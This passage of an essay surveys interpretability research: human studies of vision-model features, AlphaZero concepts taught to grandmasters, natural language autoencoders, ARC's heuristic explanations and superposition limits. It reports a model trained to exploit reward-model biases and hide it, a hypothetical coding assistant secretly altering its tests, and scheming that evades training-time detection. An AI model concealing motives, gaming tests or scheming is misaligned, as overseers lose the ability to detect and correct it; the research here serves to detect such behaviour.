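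They designed a new study to avoid both this shortcut and the mixed meanings of single neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and picked out the features that mattered most to each model's classifications. Two of the models had learned from labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and serve many purposes. In one task, participants studied images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where, then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image. In another, participants described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely the descriptions agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

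| Model | Type | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Participants' confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

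All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the older model of the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and produced the least agreement. As with the BERT neuron, a model can seem more interpretable than it is.

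Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between capability and interpretability, and conclude that the two are unrelated. Six models are too few to establish that. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for image classification, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing an image into its parts. With so few models, even −0.77 wasn't significant. The results are compatible with no relationship, but also with better models being considerably harder to interpret. They do make it unlikely that interpretability rises strongly with capability across models of this kind.

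How tightly a feature's activity concentrated on one part of the image was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.91 with people's ability to locate it. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such local features, was far easier to read than DINOv2 and is also one of the most capable models in the study. Developers may therefore be able to train for readable features without giving up much performance, although Colin and colleagues say this needs a direct test.

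Research on language models also gives that idea some support. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models whose design constrains their representations to be understandable to people. All four of its interpretability metrics improved across three orders of magnitude of computing power, which suggests that the benefits of such a design persist through at least some increase in scale. But the metrics are the paper's own, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026, and the result doesn't apply to ordinary models, which have no such constraint.

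The vision study also measured only what people can grasp quickly. Its participants were members of the public who spent 10 to 13 minutes in total. Such a short task can't show whether a concept they failed to grasp would take a month of study or is one that nobody could ever learn.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of what people can learn with effort, because machines play far better than humans and experts can study their play. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself, so it had no human concepts to copy. In 2023 Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones, and treated these directions as candidate concepts. They kept only the candidates that they could teach to another version of AlphaZero through examples and that human games did not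 already capture well. Four top grandmasters then tried a set of positions, saw how AlphaZero would have played them, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is the best evidence that a concept can come from a superhuman system, be new to people and still be teachable. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, at least some of the concepts that the model has and humans lack (C_M \ C_H) are merely unfamiliar. This evidence also supports the hope that Olah had expressed about AlphaGo Zero, a related program.

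But the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn, because Schut and colleagues removed the hardest ones before any grandmaster saw them. They dropped concepts that even another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, which are good candidates for concepts people can't learn either. Four people is also a very small sample. And a grandmaster who finds better moves might have acquired a feel for a type of position without being able to describe the concept. That could be enough to label examples for a probe but not to explain to anyone else what the model is doing.

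Chess is also an unusually favourable case for teaching a model's concepts to people. Its rules are simple and exact, a strong program can check every answer, and the grandmasters who took part had studied the game for most of their lives. If a general model outperformed specialists in chemistry, law and software security at the same time, its developer would need top experts in each field to learn its concepts, and they would have to finish before the next model came out.

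### Has anyone looked for the downturn?

Models of 2026 match or beat specialists in some fields, so the downturn that Olah predicted should be starting to show there. The nearest evidence comes from vision science, where networks used to resemble primate vision more closely as their accuracy improved. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows on three benchmarks that this resemblance has levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as networks reach human or superhuman accuracy. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) had already reported one such decline, finding that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the parts of an image that mattered most to them began to differ more from those that mattered to people.

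The shape closely resembles Olah's curve. But these studies measure whether a network resembles a primate, and people can understand many things that don't resemble them. Colin and colleagues tested the link between resemblance and understanding directly. They found almost no correlation (0.14) between how far a model relied on the same parts of an image as people did and how well people could locate its features. People were better at locating features in models that grouped things into broad categories as people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. A decline in that kind of agreement would be a more worrying sign for interpretability than a decline in visual resemblance.

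A direct test would use several models of increasing strength from one family, in a field where the weakest performs worse than specialists and the strongest performs better. Specialists would study comparable features from each model, and researchers would record how long the specialists took and how well their explanations predicted the features' activity on new inputs. If Olah is right, the time should fall at first and then rise as the models get stronger. The vision studies weren't such a test because they didn't give people time to learn, and neither was the chess experiment, which didn't compare a weaker system's concepts with a stronger one's.

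### Understandable parts and an understandable whole

Hendrycks's main argument against mechanistic interpretability is about the size of the model, not the strangeness of its concepts. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Researchers want an explanation that a person can understand and work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks thinks it unlikely that anyone could compress the model's behaviour by a factor of at least a billion, to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone did, that would suggest the model never needed to be so large. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

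Hendrycks argues that a summary of a model would leave out details that matter for safety, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases where no simple rule works, and the risks are often in those cases. He also points to a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components accounted for the task less well when the researchers changed its format slightly.

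This is a strong argument against explanations that are both short and complete, but an explanation can be long. Olah had already imagined one as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines. Programmers can work on the kernel without remembering all of it, because they look up the part they need and rely on the other parts to behave as documented. On this view, people can understand something too large for any one of them to remember if it divides into parts and someone can understand each part.

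Programmers divided the kernel into modules and chose sensible names so that other people could read it, but training doesn't reward a network for being readable. The messy heuristics that Google DeepMind's team reported may not divide up neatly. Serious security flaws have also gone unnoticed in the kernel for years, even though anyone can read it. Hendrycks's argument therefore weakens plans to prove a model safe more than plans to explain a particular incident.

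Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state what would have to be true for the more ambitious plans to work, and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its knowledge falls within some class of "explanatory complexity". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". In both versions, people have as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

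The principle is based on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any general intelligence can likewise understand any other of the same class. But the analogy leaves out the practical difficulty. With enough time and paper, a person could work through every multiplication in a language model by hand and get the right output without understanding why it was right. Understanding requires an explanation shorter than the full calculation, and Hendrycks doubts that one exists.

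The weak version leaves the same safety gap as any partial analysis, because the dangerous mechanism may be in the unexplained part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the explained share by how much of the variation in behaviour an explanation accounts for, but a rare and catastrophic behaviour would contribute hardly anything to that variation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true. They also leave open how to define the complexity class, so nobody can yet say whether a given model falls inside it. They do say that mechanistic interpretability researchers should consider working on something else if there is a convincing case against even the weak version.

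## If people cannot follow a model's concepts, can something else do the understanding?

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggested that someone with AI assistance might avoid the fall in Olah's curve, but he didn't say how they would make sense of a network. Since then Anthropic has trained AI models to translate activations into English. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants mathematical explanations that a computer could use to predict a model's behaviour.

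### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs of English instead of a sum of dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same language model:

- the target model, which stays unchanged and supplies the activations;
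- the activation verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of it;
- the activation reconstructor, which sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

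1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E means the average over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The score doesn't require readable English, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. Some early runs did collapse into garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers then paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. They still think enough further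 training would probably produce a private code.

NLAs have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt contained a plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanations referred to the user's native language without anyone having to ask about it.

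But NLA explanations also contain invented details. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanations identified "rabbit" as the planned rhyme, but they also included a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more reliable about themes than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. False claims about the text were common, and remained about as common throughout training. A person can catch an invented quotation by reading the prompt, but there is no similar way to check a claim about the model's internal reasoning.

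### Agents as auditors

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Someone also has to read the output, but an automated interpretability agent can do that too. The agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs interpretability tools, reads the results and writes a report.

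Anthropic tested such an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained the Haiku model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. As a result, it had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in its recipes. The agent had to discover the motive behind them.

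According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It had no access to the training data in either case. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not what connected them.

This is an improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, on a motive that researchers had planted in a fairly weak model. The result also depended on where in the network the NLA was trained. One trained just before the middle mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through didn't. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, which included those about the fictional study, it did well by searching alone and the NLA added nothing.

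AI systems did most of the interpretation. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that started the training, copies of the target model translated its activations, Sonnet 4.6 investigated, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports. People checked the grading by marking 22 reports themselves and adjusting the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They could do this because they knew the right answer. If the motive had involved a concept nobody understood, they would have had nothing to compare the grades with.

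An NLA suits Hubinger's purposes mainly because it starts as a copy of its target, so each new model comes with a reader of similar ability. Anthropic trained NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the much stronger Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of the five tests of whether explanations revealed information the researchers expected to be there. However, the three NLAs had different training budgets and the models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether the method gets better or worse as models become more capable.

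### Concepts without words

An NLA can report only what its verbalizer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be unverbalizable. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. A second Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), gives some idea of how much of a model's activity can be put into words.

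The paper's main tool is the Jacobian lens. A small change to an activation in a middle layer changes the final layer, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce now or later. The researchers measured this effect on a thousand prompts and averaged it:

*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*]

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, and *h*_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

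In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, but it mattered more for reasoning than its small size suggests. The researchers split the representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. When they replaced the inside part with that of another concept, the other concept's word became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part, which was much larger, had this effect in only 5%. Suppressing the J-space badly damaged multi-step reasoning but left simpler skills,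 such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, almost intact. The paper compares this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing runs automatically.

The automatic part can use information that never affects what the model says about it. When asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, it named Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage. In another task, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when the model had to report the count or use it in a further calculation.

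A concept without a ready word might behave like the character count. The model could use it all the time without the lens showing it. A direct question made the count visible because there are words for numbers, but there may be no such question for an alien concept. In its basic form, the lens links each direction to a single token, so an unfamiliar concept might appear as a handful of loosely related words. An NLA has more room to describe something new because it can write whole paragraphs, but it still has to use terms that people know.

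This might not matter much for safety, because the features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones concerned with grammar and bookkeeping. If stronger models also use words for their deliberate planning, people might still be able to read the part that matters most. On two-step questions like the spider one, swapping word directions changed the answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.5. Reasoning in words didn't decline with capability in this small comparison, but the questions were about familiar facts. A much stronger model might handle automatically what a weaker one has to reason through, as people do with practised skills, and it might then need fewer words for its most advanced work.

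### Does the text describe the activation?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score measures whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, which a false text can also do. Someone who asks for "the doctor in the red coat" may be directed to the right person even if she is a nurse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently built a system much like an NLA. Its explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

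*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested the problem directly on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The NLA's explanations still passed the reconstruction test after researchers reversed their most prominent claims, apparently because the reconstructor relied on their gist. Anthropic's own results are slightly more encouraging, since deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. The score may therefore provide some evidence about an explanation as a whole but very little about any one sentence. That is a serious weakness for safety, where a judgment about whether a model was hiding an error or hadn't noticed it might depend on one sentence.

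The critics also object that nobody can trace a verbalizer's claims back to their source. A verbalizer is an entire language model, so it can add more information of its own than a simple probe can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. For example, if an activation encodes only that the conversation is about shutting down an AI, the verbalizer might write that the model is afraid, because AIs in stories about being shut down usually are.

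Anthropic's best reply to this is a set of experiments in which researchers edited explanations. They changed the explanation of the rhyming couplet to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. But the edit might have worked only by making the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user had asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanation to mention a penalty for even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often.

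This is evidence that at least some explanations capture information that affects the model's behaviour. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Claude's public interface. The method also needs a person who understands an explanation well enough to edit it and predict the result.

Better training may reduce the invented content. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details, whereas Anthropic reported a roughly flat rate. They then trained explanations to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations instead of rebuilding a single one. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details in three model families.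 *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that two changes to the training, both more obvious, failed. It proposes training the target model itself so that simple linear readouts can recover chosen facts from its activations. Both proposals are promising for facts that somebody can check against the text or specify in advance, but nobody could do either for an alien concept.

### Explanations that nobody needs to read

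The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids the problem of translation by not requiring explanations that people can read. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's account of the agenda in 2026, describes how ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model had never done so in any test. An explanation is good if it makes this estimate accurate. Researchers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

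ARC calls its explanations mechanistic, a term it has not fully defined. Its main rule is that an explanation must never assume a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. A model that did well on a hundred inputs may do badly on the next, especially if training has taught it to look good.

The post illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if the number *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. The λ values sum to 40, so the usual sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's method starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common, which makes the initial estimate zero. It also assumes that one number's value gives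 no information about another's, so each number checked corrects the estimate for that number alone. The final estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The explanation here is the pair of assumptions, only one of which mathematicians have proved. ARC calls such reasoning heuristic because it produces a numerical estimate without requiring proof. If the estimate turned out to be badly wrong, ARC would expect some further structure in the numbers to explain why, and the explanation would have to include that structure. The belief that striking patterns always have a reason of this kind is called the no-coincidence principle.

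For neural networks, ARC conjectures that an estimator of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. Its best result is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The algorithm starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and works out the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. It estimates the network's average output more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier work, reports that methods using a model's internals also beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

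A trained network is much harder to explain because its weights aren't random, so the explanation has to include whatever structure training has added. ARC's best guess is that this involves some form of compression. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle fully specify AlphaZero. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. It also plans to record structure as it forms during training, since the structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights.

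### Flagging an unusual mechanism

ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a coding assistant's programs normally pass their tests because they work. On a new task, the program passes because the assistant has secretly changed the tests. The result looks just as good, but the explanation for earlier successes doesn't apply, so the detector flags it. The detector could do this without anyone understanding the assistant's concepts.

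This was still only a hope in 2026. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it was mostly "on the back burner". ARC had not yet fully understood any non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and the post says continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent little time on realistic data or on deciding which behaviour to reward. It had succeeded with random networks, but these haven't learned any concepts. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary, describes the programme's target as the worst case, which is very different from an average over random weights.

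A discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that would remain even if the search for explanations worked. A scheming model may behave perfectly throughout training, so the scheming contributes nothing to its performance. Explaining only the performance could leave the scheming out, while explaining everything in the network would waste effort on countless irrelevant details. ARC needs a search that includes the scheming but not those details. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. A critic commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* preferred a less ambitious project that would improve and test the assumptions behind statistical analyses of models. Someone replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda they had read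 since the work on heuristic explanations began.

### What has to be true instead

Using an NLA means trusting the interpreting model. The comprehensibility premise no longer requires people to understand the target's concepts unaided, but it does require them to be able to tell whether the interpreter is right. The verbalizer is an awkward choice of interpreter because it starts as a copy of a model that might be deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its reports may be honest even if the target's wouldn't be, because its training rewards it for capturing as much of the activation as possible. The experiment with reversed claims weakens this argument, since a false sentence may reduce the verbalizer's reward very little. A weaker model that people already trusted would be a safer interpreter, but it might not understand the stronger one.

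ARC's plan depends on whether good formal explanations exist and whether they can be found. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director calls these its two big bets. He thinks the first is very likely to succeed because people have eventually explained almost every surprising result in mathematics and physics. He puts the second at "less than 50-50". He hopes that explaining something isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and then explained many patterns by hand, so if gradient descent can find a complex behaviour, perhaps it can also find the explanation. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

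The explanations wouldn't have to fit in a person's memory, so Hendrycks's demand for a paragraph-length summary doesn't apply. But they would have to be compact enough to use, because an explanation that takes as much computing as running the model on every possible input would save nothing. ARC can at least test its methods on common behaviour. If an explanation predicts how often a model will solve a certain type of maths problem, researchers can give the model those problems and count how many it solves. They can't do the same for a catastrophe that happens once in a billion conversations, so they would have to trust that explanations which work for common behaviour also work for rare behaviour.

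## Can superposition still be untangled as models grow?

Researchers usually have to separate a feature from the others that share its dimensions before they can judge whether it makes sense to people. The tractability premise is that they can do this with a manageable amount of effort. That amount depends on how many features a model stores, how many dimensions it has, and how many features are active at the same time.

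### Why overlap costs so little

The standard demonstration comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Researchers trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths through a layer with fewer dimensions than the list has entries, and then to rebuild the list on the other side. If *x* is the original list, the rebuilt one is

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by *W* packs the features into the narrow layer, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads them out. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a slightly negative *b* lets it remove small amounts of interference. When the features were active often, the network used its dimensions for the most important ones and dropped the others. As the features became active less often, it packed in more features than it had dimensions.

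Superposition helps a network when features are rarely active together. Suppose two features are each active on one token in 1,000, independently. Dropping one of them causes an error on one token in 1,000, while giving them overlapping directions risks confusing them mainly when both are active, on one token in a million.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. This works for any colour that mixes at most two of them. But equal amounts of all three cancel out, so adding the same amount of each to a dark red gives a salmon pink at the same point. The two colours can't be told apart from the point alone, so three features fit in two dimensions only if they are never all active together.

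A network needn't represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that the toy model may leave some features unrepresented even after the best possible training, depending on the data and the width of the layer. A wider network may therefore represent rare features that a narrower one left out, so the number of features to untangle will probably rise as models grow.

### Room for billions of directions

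A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles. It has room for many more if a small overlap is acceptable, where the overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions, the chance that the overlap exceeds ε, in either sense, is at most 2·exp(−ε²*d*/2). A set of *N* random directions contains just under *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with too much overlap is less than

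*N*² · exp(−ε²*d*/2)

This is below 1 as long as *N* is at most exp(ε²*d*/4), so at least one set of that size contains no bad pair.

For *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ directions. Doubling the width to 20,000 squares that number. Princeton University's *Theory of Deep Learning* also states, without the exact constant, that a linear increase in width allows exponentially more concepts. The billion or more concepts that Amodei suspects a small model contains would fit easily.

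### The number of concepts in use at once

Storing features is easier than reading them. To read feature *j*, a probe can project the activations onto its direction, which gives

φⱼᵀ*h* = αⱼ + Σ αᵢ φⱼᵀφᵢ

where the sum covers the other active features. The first term is the strength of the feature, and the sum is interference. If the directions are random, each overlap is about 1/√*d* and is as likely to be negative as positive. With *k* other features active at strength 1, most of the interference cancels and leaves noise of about √(*k*/*d*).

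In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, 300 active features produce noise of about 0.17 against a signal of 1. A probe that reports a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.5 would give a false alarm on about one input in 500. With 3,000 active features, the noise rises to 0.55 and the false alarm rate to almost one in five. A trained probe can do better by choosing a direction that avoids the most common sources of interference, but the noise still grows as more features are active.

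More elaborate methods can recover the whole list of active features instead of one at a time. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gives a condition for when this is possible:

*d* ≥ *C* · *k* · ln(*n*/*k*)

Here *n* is the number of features in the dictionary, *k* is the number active at once, and *C* is a constant that depends on the dictionary and the method of recovery. The table shows the result for a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and then for changes to one number at a time.

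| Features in the dictionary (*n*) | Active at once (*k*) | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 300 | about 3,500·*C* |
| 340 million | 300 | about 4,200·*C* |
| 34 million | 3,000 | about 28,000·*C* |

Storing ten times as many features raises the requirement by a fifth, while having ten times as many active at once raises it eightfold. How hard superposition is to untangle therefore depends much more on how many features a model uses at once than on how many it stores.

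These numbers are illustrative. Researchers chose the 34 million figure, so it isn't a count of the model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues report that on average fewer than 300 features in their dictionaries were active on a token, but this doesn't measure *k* either, because their training method penalised active features, which lowered the number. Larger models also tend to have wider layers, so growth alone doesn't violate the condition. Growth would become a problem if the number of concepts in use increased faster than the width. A model fixing a bug in a large program might keep track of the user's goal, several possible causes and the code's conventions at once, while a weaker model would track only the current line. But nobody knows whether the number grows this way.

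The condition also describes the best case for recovery. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyzed the toy model's simpler one-step readout when each feature is either on or off. They proved that it almost always correctly identifies a random set of active features if the set contains at most on the order of *d*/log *n* features. If the readout has to work for every possible set, the limit for a random dictionary falls to the order of √(*d*/log *n*). With *d* = 10,000 dimensions and *n* = 34 million features, these limits are about 580 and 24, ignoring constants.

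The gap arises because random overlaps mostly cancel, whereas the features in an unlucky combination can all push the reading the same way. A monitor might therefore work on nearly all ordinary inputs and fail on a particular combination of a few dozen features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) connects such interference to adversarial vulnerability, a network's tendency to make mistakes on inputs altered slightly to fool it. Slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish storing features as directions from being able to extract them with linear probes, and note a quantitative gap between what the two require.

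All these results assume the dictionary is known. Researchers studying a real model must infer the directions from its activations alone, and training may not find the right dictionary even though recovery is possible in principle. According to Barez and colleagues, classical theory guarantees finding the right dictionary when its directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Language models probably don't meet this condition because many of their features are correlated. Several dictionaries may then fit the same activations equally well.

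### What large dictionaries achieved

A sparse autoencoder looks for a dictionary by trying to minimise

E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ αᵢ], where *ĥ* = *b* + Σ αᵢφᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths αᵢ, which are never negative, so the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by leaving most features inactive. λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Each direction φᵢ has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The penalty also makes the features that remain active look weaker than they are. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty and kept only the *k* strongest features for each token.

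In 2024 it was still unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Many of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Dictionary size | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
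| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had fewer dead features because Gao and colleagues changed how training started and added a loss term that trained the dead features. Dead features therefore turned out to be mostly an engineering problem.

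Reconstructing the activations was harder. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations harms a model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores highly, so Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with computing power.

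The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* reports OpenAI's estimate that a complete account of GPT-4 would take billions or trillions of features. OpenAI said this would be challenging even with its improved techniques. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026.

### The error that remains

A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of the variation in GPT-4's activations that *n* features leave unexplained when *k* are active:

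exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

Only the first part shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, the formula gives about 30% unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million features, and 20 of those percentage points would remain with a dictionary of any size. Allowing 128 active features lowers this floor only to about 18%.

Reducing the unexplained share further takes much more compute. Ten times as many features would reduce it from 30% to about 27%. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of training text needed grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of text, so the larger dictionary would need about 45 times as much. This estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, and they expect the trend in training text to break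 at some point, but it shows that the returns were already poor.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and could only suggest that the activations contained noise or some structure other than sparse features. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the leftover error later in 2024 in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They could predict about half of the error vector from the original activations with a simple linear formula, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. The other half of the error seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, but it accounted for a proportional share of the drop in the model's performance when they put the reconstruction back into the model. Developers therefore can't safely ignore that half, and a larger autoencoder may not help.

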